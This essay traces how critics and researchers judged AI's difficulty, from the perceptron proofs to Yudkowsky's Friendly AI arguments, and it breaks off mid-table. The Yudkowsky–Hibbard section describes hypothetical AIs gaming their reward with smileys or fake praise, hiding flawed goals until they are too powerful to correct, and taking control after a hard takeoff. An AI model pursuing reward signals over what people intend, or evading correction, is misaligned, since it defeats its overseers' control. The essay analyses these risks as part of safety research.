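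Lighthill judged the methods of 1972 well. General problem-solvers did fail for the reason he gave, and no twentieth-century program could learn and reason across a large body of knowledge. He was less reliable about which particular tasks were out of reach. He put the recognition of handwritten characters "completely" beyond reach, yet within his own horizon of twenty-five years, banks were using neural networks to read handwritten sums on cheques. Neural networks are a family of learning programs, and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved in 1969 that the simplest of them, perceptrons, were severely limited. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, largely by searching faster. Lighthill made no claim about the goal itself beyond the year 2000, because he thought such speculation too uncertain to guide decisions. That rule is sensible for a forecast, but it works poorly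 for a research budget because it gives no weight to benefits that take longer than twenty-five years to arrive, and much of what people now value in AI took about fifty.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, had made a more sweeping claim about the difficulty of AI, but he neither controlled nor advised on any budget. In "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", written for the RAND Corporation in 1965, he compared AI researchers to alchemists who mistook early success with mercury for progress towards gold. He argued that people rely on a vague awareness of the whole situation, a sense of what is essential and a tolerance for ambiguity, and that no digital computer following explicit rules could match this. AI researchers were furious. Papert wrote a long rebuttal, and in 1967 a chess program beat Dreyfus. But ARPA kept funding MIT's AI laboratory, and there is little sign that Dreyfus cost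 the field any money in those years. He was right that handwritten rules would not capture common sense, but wrong to think that the digital computer was the obstacle. Neural networks now do much of what he thought impossible, and they run on digital computers using rules learned from examples.

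## Minsky and Papert's proofs of what perceptrons cannot do, 1969

ALPAC and Lighthill judged whole fields by surveying what researchers had achieved. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT, both trained as mathematicians, instead proved that one type of simple neural network cannot do certain tasks, no matter how long it is trained. By the usual account, their book *Perceptrons* (1969) stopped research on neural networks for more than a decade.

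### A weighted sum and a threshold

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron to the press in 1958, with support from the US Office of Naval Research. He simulated it on an IBM computer and showed it squares placed at random on the left or right of its field of view. It identified the correct side in 97 of 100 trials. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a later machine to "reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) explains that the machine responded only to which part of the field was filled, and could not have recognised that a square on the left and a square on the right were the same shape.

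The basic unit of a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold t. With two inputs x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, it fires if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t. Training adjusts the weights after each mistake. Rosenblatt proved that if any set of weights does the task, this procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections. But for some tasks no such weights exist.

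The simplest example is exclusive-or, where the unit should fire if exactly one of its two inputs is on.

| x₁ | x₂ | Should it fire? | Condition on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | w₁ > t |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | w₂ > t |
| 1 | 1 | No | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the last row. So no single unit can compute exclusive-or.

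Adding one "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. The hidden unit fires only when both inputs are on. Its connection to the output unit has a weight of −2, the direct connections from the inputs have a weight of 1, and the output threshold is 0.5. One active input produces a total of 1, so the output unit fires. Two active inputs produce 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it doesn't. Specialists knew all this years before the book, and J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks in a 1961 review. But specialists lacked a reliable rule for training the hidden units.

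### Parity and connectedness

Minsky and Papert studied a larger machine of the kind Rosenblatt had built. Its "retina" is a grid of points that are on or off. Each association unit in the next layer computes a fixed yes-or-no function of the points connected to it. The output unit takes a weighted sum of these units' outputs, and training changes only the weights in that sum. Rosenblatt's Mark 1 had a retina of 400 points and 512 association units, each connected to at most 40 points.

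A theory of perceptrons has to restrict the association units, because a single unit that received the whole retina and could compute anything would solve every problem by itself. Minsky and Papert therefore defined the order of a perceptron as the largest number of retina points that feed into any one association unit. The order of a predicate, meaning a yes-or-no question about the picture, is the smallest order of any perceptron that answers it correctly for every picture. They thought parallel computation was worthwhile only if the machine could build its answer from small, local pieces. This requires the order to stay fixed as the retina grows.

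The parity predicate is true when the number of active points is odd. Minsky and Papert proved that its order equals the number of points on the retina, so on a 400-point retina at least one association unit must be connected to all 400. Suppose that no unit is connected to more than k points. Because parity depends only on how many points are active, averaging the weights over every rearrangement of the retina leaves the answers correct. It also turns the weighted sum into a polynomial of degree at most k in the number of active points. As that number rises from 0 to 400, the correct answer changes 400 times, so the polynomial must cross the threshold 400 times. A polynomial of degree k can do so at most k times, so k is at least 400. Exclusive-or is the same problem on a retina of two points.

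The connectedness predicate is true when all the active points form a single figure. Its order also grows without limit as the retina grows, and on a grid of 100 by 100 some units need many hundreds of points. A shorter argument covers perceptrons whose association units each receive points from a small circle. It starts with a long figure in two pieces. A small change at either the left end or the right end joins the pieces, but making both changes leaves two pieces again, so the correct answer is the exclusive-or of the two changes. If the ends are too far apart for any one circle to reach both, the effects of the two changes on the weighted sum add up. To give the right answer for each change alone, the machine must have a sum that rises above the threshold each time. Both changes together then raise the sum even further, and the machine wrongly reports a connected figure.

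Minsky and Papert pointed out that an ordinary computer program solves both problems easily with very little memory. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people are bad at them too. Rosenblatt had wanted a model of human perception, and nobody can tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. This is a fair defence of perceptrons as psychology, but it is less help to an engineer who wants a machine that recognises objects.

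The theorems apply to networks without loops that have one layer of adjustable weights and association units of limited reach. No training method can overcome these limits, because the required weights do not exist. The theorems do not apply to deeper networks. For example, a deeper network can find the parity of 400 points by taking the exclusive-or of the points in pairs, then of the 200 results in pairs, and so on until one result remains after nine rounds. If each round uses the hidden-unit design above, no unit needs more than three incoming connections.

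### The conjecture about deeper networks

Minsky and Papert discussed multilayer machines only briefly. They saw no reason to think that the perceptron's virtues, such as its learning theorem, would carry over, and they reported an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They also considered confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem, and allowed that somebody might find a powerful learning theorem. In a 1971 report for funding agencies, they admitted that almost nothing was known about what one type of network with a hidden layer could compute, but they believed it could do little more than a low-order perceptron.

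The opinion appeared beside several years' worth of difficult proofs, and a hurried reader could easily give it the same authority. Block attacked the book on this point, writing that Minsky and Papert had treated what Rosenblatt's group considered "a temporary handhold" as the final structure.

### Whether the book stopped the research

Researchers continued to work on symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules to manipulate symbols and which Minsky favoured, throughout the decade and a half after the book. The strong version of the usual story, which Triple Ampersand (2020) summarises, is therefore plainly wrong to say that the book led to an AI winter with no AI research in that period. The claim that the book stopped work on neural networks is more plausible, and Olazaran tested it for his thesis by interviewing many of the people involved.

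Two of the three main American groups had left the field before the book came out. At Stanford, Bernard Widrow's group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in finding a general way to train more than one layer. By about 1966 Widrow had moved to adaptive filters. The rule he had developed for single units worked very well there and later helped cancel echoes on telephone lines. The group at the Stanford Research Institute met the same obstacle while its money was running out. It hired one of Minsky's former students to teach its members the programming language LISP and turned to building a mobile robot, Shakey, with funds from ARPA.

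Rosenblatt carried on, but he was already short of money. Marvin Denicoff, who handled research funding at ONR, told Olazaran that the office could offer about $40,000 or $50,000, whereas ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Rosenblatt had been failing to attract such sums since well before 1969, and Denicoff thought this was because he did not promise a large practical benefit. Marshall Yovits, who had managed ONR's support for the perceptron, thought a large machine would have been pointless at the time. Then the Mansfield Amendment to the defence budget for 1970 required research funded by the military to have direct military relevance, and a colleague at Cornell blamed it for the loss of Rosenblatt's remaining grants. Rosenblatt was still working on Tobermory, a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak, shortly before he died in a boating accident in 1971.

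These dates rule out the book as the cause of the first decline, but Minsky and Papert may still have contributed to it. Minsky had published criticisms of perceptrons in 1961, argued with Rosenblatt at conferences and advised SRI as a consultant. Charles Rosen, of the SRI group, recalled that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". He also said that it took up to two years to sell the robot project to ARPA, partly because some of the people he had to persuade disliked perceptrons. The book's arguments could therefore have deterred people well before it was published. Still, the researchers who left mostly said they did so because they could not train the hidden layers.

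Olazaran (1996) himself puts more weight on social causes. *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* argues that people came to read the proofs as a reason to abandon neural networks because symbolic AI was becoming established and needed to justify its position. His thesis gives the example of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two leaders of symbolic AI, who in 1976 counted the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their approach. But there were few competing hypotheses partly because hardly anyone was funding work on them, so the argument was circular and made the lack of research on neural networks look like a scientific result.

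Olazaran goes too far, though, when he treats one side's technical superiority purely as a product of how a controversy ends. His school of sociology takes this as a rule of method, but his interviews don't support it. Widrow had every incentive to make multilayer networks work and years to try, but he didn't succeed. The social explanation better explains why so few people returned to the problem afterwards. Stephen Grossberg, who continued through the 1970s, complained of the "dampening effects" of Minsky and Papert's hostility.

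### What Minsky and Papert said later

In 1981 Minsky told the writer Jeremy Bernstein that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969, and that his and Papert's book "put a stop to those". He thought the book had been too good, because he and Papert had finished all the easy problems and left nothing for students to do. Bernstein reported that Minsky had seen killing the perceptron, or at least establishing its limits, as a sort of social service to the field.

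By 1988 neural networks were back in fashion. In an expanded edition of the book, Minsky and Papert attributed the field's earlier decline to a lack of good learning methods and adequate theory, and maintained that little of significance had changed since 1969. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the research and said that he and Minsky had wanted to stop funds and effort from going into misleading practical applications. But he insisted that their main purpose was to find out which tasks suit which machines, and wrote that more than half of the book concerns things that perceptrons can do. In his view, the AI community took the work as a proof that neural networks were "universally bad" because it was looking for one universal mechanism.

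Papert's defence describes the theorems fairly. It is less convincing about the book as a whole, because he and Minsky had extended their pessimism to multilayer networks and had hoped to influence funding. Minsky's earlier boast also makes it hard to believe that the broad reading was just other people's mistake.

### Training the hidden units

Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised in 1986, revived the field. In a unit with a sharp threshold, a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect on the output, which gives little guidance on how to adjust the weight. Backpropagation uses units whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Researchers can then use calculus to work out how much the network's error would change if any one weight changed slightly, even a weight several layers back from the output.

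Suppose that a hidden unit receives input x through weight w and has output h, which goes to the output unit through weight v. The network's answer is y, the correct answer is d, and the error E is half the square of y − d. For the usual smooth unit,

∂E/∂w = (y − d) × y(1 − y) × v × h(1 − h) × x

If y = 0.6, d = 1, v = 2, h = 0.5 and x = 1, the result is −0.4 × 0.24 × 2 × 0.25 × 1 = −0.048. The minus sign means that a slightly larger w would reduce the error, so the training procedure raises w by a small multiple of 0.048. It adjusts every weight this way, working back from the output, and repeats this for many examples.

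One of the demonstrations was a network that learned exclusive-or. Papert noted that it needed 2,232 training steps to learn four cases, and he doubted that methods tested on toy problems would work at a realistic size. His doubt was reasonable in 1988, especially because backpropagation lacks the guarantee of success that Rosenblatt had for single units, but he turned out to be wrong. *Neurons spike back* (2018), a history of symbolic AI and neural networks, links the later return of neural networks to huge datasets and much greater computing power. Developers now use backpropagation to train language models with billions of weights.

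Papert also remarked that the demonstrations of the 1980s ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He meant this as a criticism of the excitement, but it is also the best evidence that discouragement held the field back. Paul Werbos had described backpropagation for neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis, and hardly anyone took it up. If the computers were good enough and the method was available, the field may have lost about ten years because too few people worked on it. Without that delay, the practical successes that needed the data and hardware of the 2010s would still have come far less than ten years earlier.

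The theorems could have helped anyone who kept to their scope choose a project, because they gave a good reason to stop building bigger single-layer machines and look for a way to train hidden units. Exclusive-or and parity later served as tests of whether a training method worked. But researchers who took the proofs to rule out neural networks in general had a reason to leave the field. By Cotton-Barratt's reasoning about neglected problems, an extra researcher was unusually valuable at that time because nearly everyone else had left.

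## Yudkowsky's case for working on Friendly AI although it is hard

Almost nobody was working on Friendly AI when Eliezer Yudkowsky began writing about it around 2000, so it had few researchers to lose, unlike neural network research, which had lost most of its people around 1970. Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who had helped found the Singularity Institute, at first wanted to build a superhuman AI as soon as possible. When he came to believe that making one safe was extremely hard, he shelved his plans to build it and argued that people should start working on safety immediately.

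Others had seen the danger long before. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control, a remark included in a timeline by Muehlhauser (2012), who was then running the institute. I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1959, six years before his better-known paper, and already thought that the machines would need goals friendly to people, but neither he nor Turing tried to design such goals.

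### The design of 2001

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) worked on Friendly AI despite its difficulty. The document is almost as long as a book, and much of it is about how to design an AI's goals. Yudkowsky expected that an AI might quickly improve itself far beyond the human level, so he assumed that nobody could restrain it by force and ruled out any safeguard that would work only while the AI had limited intelligence or believed something false.

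He illustrated one requirement with an imaginary planet where two political factions fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, but they disagree about which side is safer. If the programmers of a traffic-control AI build in the rule "drive on the right" and the left turns out to be safer, the AI will keep causing deaths. If they instead give it the goal of preventing accidents, it can use the evidence to choose the safer side. The programmers can therefore be wrong about which side is safer, as long as they give the AI the right goal.

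The programmers might also get the goal wrong. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat its goals as a possibly faulty attempt at what its programmers had in mind, and to learn from their corrections. It would also model the process that created it, so that it could find mistakes they had made without noticing. He called this last feature "causal validity semantics". Ideally, the AI would do the right thing even if every programmer had misunderstood what that was.

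All this relies heavily on the AI's own judgment. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected that Yudkowsky's full definition of friendliness required the AI to know most people well enough to distinguish what all human minds share from what varies between them. Only a superintelligence could do that, so the definition gave no standard for the values that would guide the AI while it was becoming one. This was a real gap, because a system that starts with the wrong values may have no reason to replace them with the right ones.

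Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who later objected to the institute's position, said he had not read anything as intelligent about AI in many years. Yudkowsky soon lost faith in the design. In a June 2006 email exchange included in Hibbard's *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), he wrote that he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he would still call correct, except perhaps his derivation of a standard result in probability theory. He stood by some of its criticisms of other methods. When he announced a draft of a new introduction to the subject, he asked people to redirect their links from the old document to the new one.

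### Not ready to write code

According to Yudkowsky's 2008 blog post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, his thinking changed decisively in late 2002. He realised that the AI designs he had proposed in 1997, as far as they made sense at all, would have led to catastrophe. He had known about the risk for some time and had argued carefully for accepting it, for example because a team that paused to work on safety might lose to a careless rival. Now he took the possibility of his own failure seriously. He wrote that he was "not being graded on a curve", meaning that being better than every rival would not save anyone if the problem was too hard for all of them.

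Yudkowsky stopped work on his AI project because he thought that only a tiny proportion of possible designs would be safe. Someone who doesn't understand the problem can always say that their favourite design might be safe. Yudkowsky compared this to asking how anyone can be sure that a lottery ticket won't win, since not knowing whether a design is safe doesn't make it likely to be. He concluded that more effort on the project would do more harm, and decided to build nothing until he knew it was safe.

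Yudkowsky thought that researchers lost respect by admitting the difficulty. He complained that AGI researchers and the public respected people who had code, or who said they could write it once they had funding, but did not recognise the position of someone who intended to build an AGI, did not yet know how, and was trying to find out. His evidence is only his own experience, but if he was right, researchers in that small field had a strong incentive to play down the difficulty.

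In the comments, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a team that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race. Another reader replied that there is no point in building AGI faster unless you know that the outcome will be good.

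Both of Legg's expectations look sound. Companies, including his own, have built extremely capable systems while the safety problem remains unsolved, and much of what researchers now know about alignment comes from studying particular models. But if safety takes longer, that is a reason to start on it earlier, not to launch an AI the team cannot trust. However, if a less careful team launches a dangerous system anyway, the first team's restraint will only have delayed it.

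Another commenter compared Yudkowsky to someone who plans to spend his life thinking about the Great American Novel and then write it, and added that a position can't fail if it is never tested. This was unkind but partly fair. Yudkowsky had good reason not to build an AGI, but experiments with small, weak programs would have hurt nobody and might have shown him some of his mistakes. Instead he turned to teaching and wrote a long series of posts on rationality, which drew new people to the institute. In 2011 he still planned to study mathematics for at least a year before focusing on the theory of self-modifying AI.

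### The argument against waiting

The new introduction was "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", which Yudkowsky drafted in 2006 and published as a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic. Yudkowsky agreed at the outset that AI was hard, but he did not think this was why the field had a bad reputation. Making a star out of hydrogen is also hard, he argued, but astronomers aren't ridiculed for failing to do it because they never promised to. He thought AI researchers had embarrassed themselves by believing that they understood intelligence much better than they did.

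People often told Yudkowsky that Friendly AI was impossible, because a sufficiently powerful AI could rewrite its own code and remove any restriction. He replied that being able to do something is different from wanting to. He would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he does not want people to die, and an AI with good goals would have the same kind of reason to keep them. It might still change them by accident, so he suggested that it might verify changes to itself much as chip makers verify their designs. Chip makers must avoid any mistake among 155 million transistors, so engineers choose the main steps of a mathematical proof that the design is correct, one program fills in the details, and a simpler program checks every step. He did not work out how an AI would do this.

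Yudkowsky argued that calling a problem impossible is a claim about every approach that anybody will ever think of, so a single success refutes it. He thought it more likely that a solution existed but that nobody would get around to finding it in time. The logic is correct but not enough to make his case, because a funder can turn down a project without believing it is impossible if they think the money would do more good elsewhere.

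Other people saw no hurry because AI had progressed so slowly. Yudkowsky answered with the history of nuclear power. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Nine years later Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked uranium and graphite until each fission caused, on average, 1.0006 further fissions. The reaction then doubled every two minutes, or about every 1,200 generations of neutrons. If the average had been 0.9994, one fission would have led to only about 1,700 in total before the reaction died out. The physicists had added material slowly and steadily, but the pile behaved quite differently once the average passed 1.

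An AI that improves itself might cross a similar threshold, in which case slow progress beforehand would give little warning. The analogy is not evidence that AI has such a threshold, and progress since 2008, though fast, has happened publicly over years. But the analogy does show that slow research is a poor guide to how fast the finished machine will develop, and Yudkowsky needed only that point to answer people who wanted to wait.

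Yudkowsky's best argument for starting early was about computing power. Better computers let people build an AI with less understanding of how it works. In the extreme case, natural selection produced human intelligence with no understanding at all, through an enormous amount of trial and error. But Yudkowsky saw no obvious reason why faster computers would make it easier to give an AI good goals. Building AI would therefore get easier every year while making it safe would not, and anyone who waited would have less time to solve an equally hard problem.

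Yudkowsky's argument has held up well in one respect, since developers have built today's systems with huge amounts of computing power and only a limited understanding of how they work. But he did not expect neural networks to be the route to AI, and he compared the early faith in them to alchemy. He also overlooked one advantage of waiting, which is that powerful computers give safety researchers working systems to study.

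### The anti-science objection

Near the end of the chapter, Yudkowsky addressed an objection from people who agreed that Friendly AI was important but thought nobody yet knew enough to work on it. They argued that an attempt now would fail or would produce "anti-science", by which he meant a mess of false solutions. He considered this worth worrying about.

Yudkowsky thought that much of the knowledge researchers needed already existed but was scattered across decision theory, probability theory, information theory, evolutionary biology, evolutionary psychology, cognitive psychology and AI. No curriculum combined these fields, so there was no pool of trained people. On this view, the obstacle was partly a lack of preparation, which people could remedy.

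Yudkowsky cited the "ten-year rule" that nobody does outstanding work in any field without at least ten years of effort. Mozart was composing symphonies at four, but he needed another thirteen years to start writing great ones. People who were going to make progress on Friendly AI would therefore have to begin training full-time years before the world urgently needed them. If, to use invented numbers, AGI arrives in 2040 and trained people need fifteen years to solve the problem, they must start their ten years of training by 2015, when AGI is still twenty-five years away. A harder problem would take longer to solve, so they would have to start even earlier.

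Muehlhauser later made the same argument on behalf of MIRI. In a passage that appears in *what you wanted to know about ai part ii*, a post on the machine learning blog FastML, he wrote that AGI safety looked harder than managing climate change and would need several decades of careful preparation. This was MIRI's reason for wanting more work immediately, and he did not claim that AGI was likely within ten or twenty years. The post is skeptical and compares the fear of AI to the fear of asteroids or hostile aliens. But Muehlhauser's argument requires only a fair chance that AGI will arrive before an unhurried research programme would finish.

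The ten-year rule is weaker support than it seems. It comes from fields such as music and tennis, where people have long agreed on what counts as outstanding. People trained in neighbouring fields can join a new one, and an experienced mathematician or programmer might do something useful there, if not outstanding, in far less than ten years.

Yudkowsky argued that people still need to solve a problem they are unprepared for, because being unprepared does not remove the risk. If research on Friendly AI really was premature, he argued, people should find out as fast as they could how to make it possible. He also asked how long the objectors had studied before deciding that too little science was known, since there is far more science than any one person can learn.

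However, the need does not show that the work would succeed. Yudkowsky gave the example of a medieval peasant who would have to invent a cure for tuberculosis to survive. A century of full-time research by peasants would probably have produced only false cures, as people who feared anti-science would predict. Yudkowsky's reply works only if people can take some preparatory step now. Training a few people in the scattered subjects was such a step, and it required little enough effort to be worth taking even with a modest chance of success.

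Yudkowsky ended by pointing out that stars, chemistry and life had each baffled investigators for generations and come to seem beyond the reach of science. The physicist Lord Kelvin believed that the influence of life on matter was "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry" that people had so far attempted. Biologists have since explained a great deal of it. Such cases show how easily people assume that an unsolved problem is unsolvable. But Yudkowsky chose only problems that scientists went on to solve, and some others, such as building a perpetual motion machine, proved impossible. Biologists also had generations in which to fail and try again, whereas he expected work on Friendly AI to face a deadline and perhaps allow only one attempt. The history supports his claim that Friendly AI may be solvable, but it doesn't show that anyone will solve it in time.

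### The warning about money

Yudkowsky did not think donors should give as much as possible. If the Gates Foundation suddenly offered a hundred million dollars for work on Friendly AI, he wrote, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to look relevant. They would not be truly interested, since they had shown no curiosity before the money appeared. While the subject was unfashionable, at least the people who talked about it probably cared about it.

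Yudkowsky wanted considerably more funding for the field than it had. He recommended multi-year grants that would let brilliant young scientists without a track record study the problem full-time, if they had become interested in it on their own. He feared that a Manhattan Project at this early stage would mostly add noise.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the warning depends on. Suppose twenty committed researchers each produce one result a year, and half of those results are sound. A large grant programme then attracts a thousand newcomers, who also produce one result each, but only one in fifty of their results is sound.

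| | Results a year | Sound | Unsound | Share that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| After it | 1,020 | 30 | 990 | 3% |

The number of sound results triples, although their share falls sharply. If readers can tell good work from bad, the programme has helped, though each sound result has taken a lot of resources. If they can't, the good work will be harder to find than before, and somebody may build an AI on one of the 990 unsound results. The logarithmic model of research leaves this out because it treats every unit of effort as equally good.

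False results waste time and money in any field, but Yudkowsky had reason to fear them more in Friendly AI research. He thought that ignorance about Friendly AI is not deadly as long as people know they are ignorant, and that catastrophe would come from mistakenly believing that an AI will be friendly. A research programme that produced a lot of false confidence could therefore leave the world worse off than no programme at all.

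He gave no evidence that money has this effect, and his assumption about motives is doubtful. Scientists often become interested in a problem because a grant gives them time to think about it, and someone with rent to pay may be curious about a subject for years without working on it. Funders could also avoid much of the danger by growing slowly and using expert reviewers. Small grants to people who already cared made sense for such a tiny field. Grant programmes since 2015 are a better test of what larger sums do.

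### Hibbard's design and the smiling faces

Hibbard also believed that safety was worth working on. In 2001 he had published a design based on reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns to act in ways that bring more of a signal called a reward. Hibbard proposed to train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the result into more powerful machines as their basic values, with human happiness as the reward.

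Yudkowsky used this proposal in his chapter as an example of what he called technical failure, in which a program does not do what its makers think it will. He compared it to a story about the US Army, in which researchers trained a neural network on fifty photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and fifty of trees alone. The network then correctly sorted a hundred new photographs, but when the Pentagon tested it, it did no better than chance. The researchers' photographs with tanks had all been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky warned that the story might be apocryphal but noted that engineers do meet failures of this type.

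Yudkowsky asked whether an AI that had learned from smiling human faces might also count a tiny smiley face as a smile. A superintelligence with the goal of producing smiles could then fill the galaxy with microscopic smileys. While the AI was still weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so its makers would see nothing wrong until it was too powerful to correct.

In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky's example contradicts itself because it requires an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. He also complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates an AI's motives from its means, with one simple kind of neural network.

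Yudkowsky answered in the email exchange that telling two pictures apart is easy, but the AI must also decide which of them counts as an example of what its makers want. He imagined an AI that trains on fifteen pictures and later encounters eighteen new ones.

| Subject | Training pictures | New pictures | Intended label | Another label that fits the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human smiles | 3, all positive | 2 | Positive | Positive |
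| Dogs, cats, boats and a car | 12, all negative | 8 | Negative | Negative |
| Smiley faces | None | 3 | Negative | Positive |
| Galaxies and nanofactories | None | 5 | Negative | Negative |

Both ways of labelling fit the training pictures perfectly. There are 2^18, or 262,144, ways to label the eighteen new pictures, and all of them are consistent with the fifteen examples. More intelligence alone does not identify the intended one, because that depends on what the programmers wanted, and this information has to come from somewhere other than the pictures.

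Hibbard thought an AI could learn what counts as a human from human consensus. He argued that people agree almost unanimously on this, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI would learn to classify as they do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. In his revised 2004 design, people's expressions of agreement would train the AI to recognise happiness, and happiness would then reinforce its actions. Yudkowsky replied that this design had the same fault, because an AI rewarded for signs of agreement might build tiny loudspeakers that play "Good job!"

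Hibbard was right that a powerful AI would know what people mean. Current language models can explain why a smiley face isn't a happy person, and Yudkowsky's choice of example made the danger look sillier than it is. But an AI can know what people want without pursuing it. Hibbard's design needs a reward that depends on real agreement, even if the AI becomes very good at producing the outward signs of it, and he did not explain how to make one. Yudkowsky had shown that making reinforcement learning succeed would take a lot of work, but not that it must fail.

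Hibbard and Yudkowsky both kept working on the problem despite serious faults in their designs. By 2006 Hibbard had given up the fixed recognition of happiness, and he wrote that he would intervene if anybody tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper. Yudkowsky had by then disowned nearly everything he had proposed in 2001.

### Who would choose the goals

Hibbard also thought Yudkowsky was neglecting politics. In his 2003 critique he predicted that companies and governments would own the most powerful AIs and would give them goals that served profit or power, regardless of what their researchers wanted. These AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers that a researcher with a five-thousand-dollar computer could not match. Hibbard wanted a public movement strong enough to force regulation, including an agency to monitor AI development.

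In 2001 Yudkowsky expected any rules from Congress to be "completely unworkable". He relied on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to handle safety well. In the later chapter he made a better argument, based on how many people each strategy needs. He thought strategies that fail if a single group refuses to cooperate were hopeless, and that winning over a majority of voters or countries takes decades and a lot of luck. He considered a strategy that needs only enough talent and money in one place usually the most plausible, since raising a hundred million dollars is vastly easier than changing world politics.

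Yudkowsky thought that AI probably allowed such a local strategy, because the first AI to pass some threshold of intelligence might be able to stop any later one from doing harm. One team would then have to solve the problem only once. But it would have to succeed on the first attempt, before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard, and he considered this extremely difficult. If AI developed without sudden jumps, he expected that people could switch to a strategy in which most AIs were friendly.

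Hibbard has turned out to be right about ownership. A few very rich companies build the leading systems in enormous data centres, and commercial interests influence what those systems do. Yudkowsky's early trust in the brightest researchers looks naive, and he later favoured international restrictions himself. But an agency can require companies to build safe systems only if somebody knows how to build one, or at least how to recognise one. The technical research is therefore still just as necessary, although Hibbard's political problem makes the whole task harder.

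### Allen's complaint about practical advice

In 2012 Yudkowsky published a shorter version of the chapter, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, in the collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. It came with a reply by Colin Allen, a philosopher who had co-written a book on how to build moral machines. Allen agreed that people had only the vaguest ideas about how to build intelligent machines, and he accepted Yudkowsky's warnings. But he compared them to the stockbroker's advice to "buy low, sell high", which is true but useless. Engineers who know that they must choose the right target and beware of systems that work only under test conditions still do not know where to begin.

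This is largely correct as a criticism of the engineering. Yudkowsky had published only one detailed design, and he had disowned it. The 2008 chapter at least offered advice about training and funding, but the version Allen reviewed ended with the problem of getting a program to do what its makers mean, and apparently left out that advice.

Allen also noted that Yudkowsky cited nothing more recent than 2004, although other people had since proposed quite specific architectures for well-behaved autonomous systems. He asked whether any of this work was on the right track and, if not, why not. That was a fair question about a text from 2012. Yudkowsky could have answered that a design which works for a robot of limited ability may fail once the machine is far more intelligent than its makers. But he would have needed to show this for particular designs. Readers who wanted to help would have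 learned more from one such analysis than from the story about the tanks, which Allen remembered hearing over twenty-five years earlier.

Allen's most useful point was that engineers never start with only a target. They modify inherited designs, test them and modify them again. The risks of AI therefore depend on how it is developed. An AI that reasons from explicit rules may fail differently from one that learns from the bottom up, and one developed from self-driving cars may be dangerous in different ways from one developed from military robots. This is a good argument for leaving some of the safety work until later, because nobody in 2008 could study the failures of systems that did not exist. Researchers now do much of their safety work by testing and altering large language models. A young scientist who followed Yudkowsky's advice in 2008 and trained for ten years had to guess which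 subjects would matter, and nothing on Yudkowsky's list indicated that experience with large neural networks would be among the most useful.

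## Two objections to the Singularity Institute: Goertzel in 2010 and Karnofsky in 2012

Some of the sharpest criticism of the Singularity Institute came from people who agreed that AI could be extremely dangerous. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who had praised Yudkowsky's 2001 design, feared that demanding provable safety would hold back AGI and the benefits he expected from it. Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought Friendly AI was too hard for the institute's plan to work, and he advised donors not to give to it.

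### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

The Singularity Institute helped fund Goertzel's open-source AGI project, OpenCog, in 2008 and gave him the title of director of research, but it later decided OpenCog was outside its focus. When he wrote about his AGI work on his blog in 2010, readers influenced by the institute told him they hoped OpenCog would fail, because its success would kill everybody. One compared building an AGI without being completely certain it was safe to committing the Holocaust.

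In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) replied to a belief he attributed to the institute, that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to wipe out humanity. He found no clear argument for this in the institute's writings, so he put one together himself. This argument relies on a "hard takeoff", in which an AGI improves itself so fast that people have little hope of stopping it. The table gives his verdict on each premise, taken from the full post, which the futurist think tank IEET republished.

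| Premise | Goertzel's view |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people. | Reasonably plausible, but he was not convinced. |
| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for them. | Doubtful. Human values have changed throughout history, take many forms and are fairly robust. |
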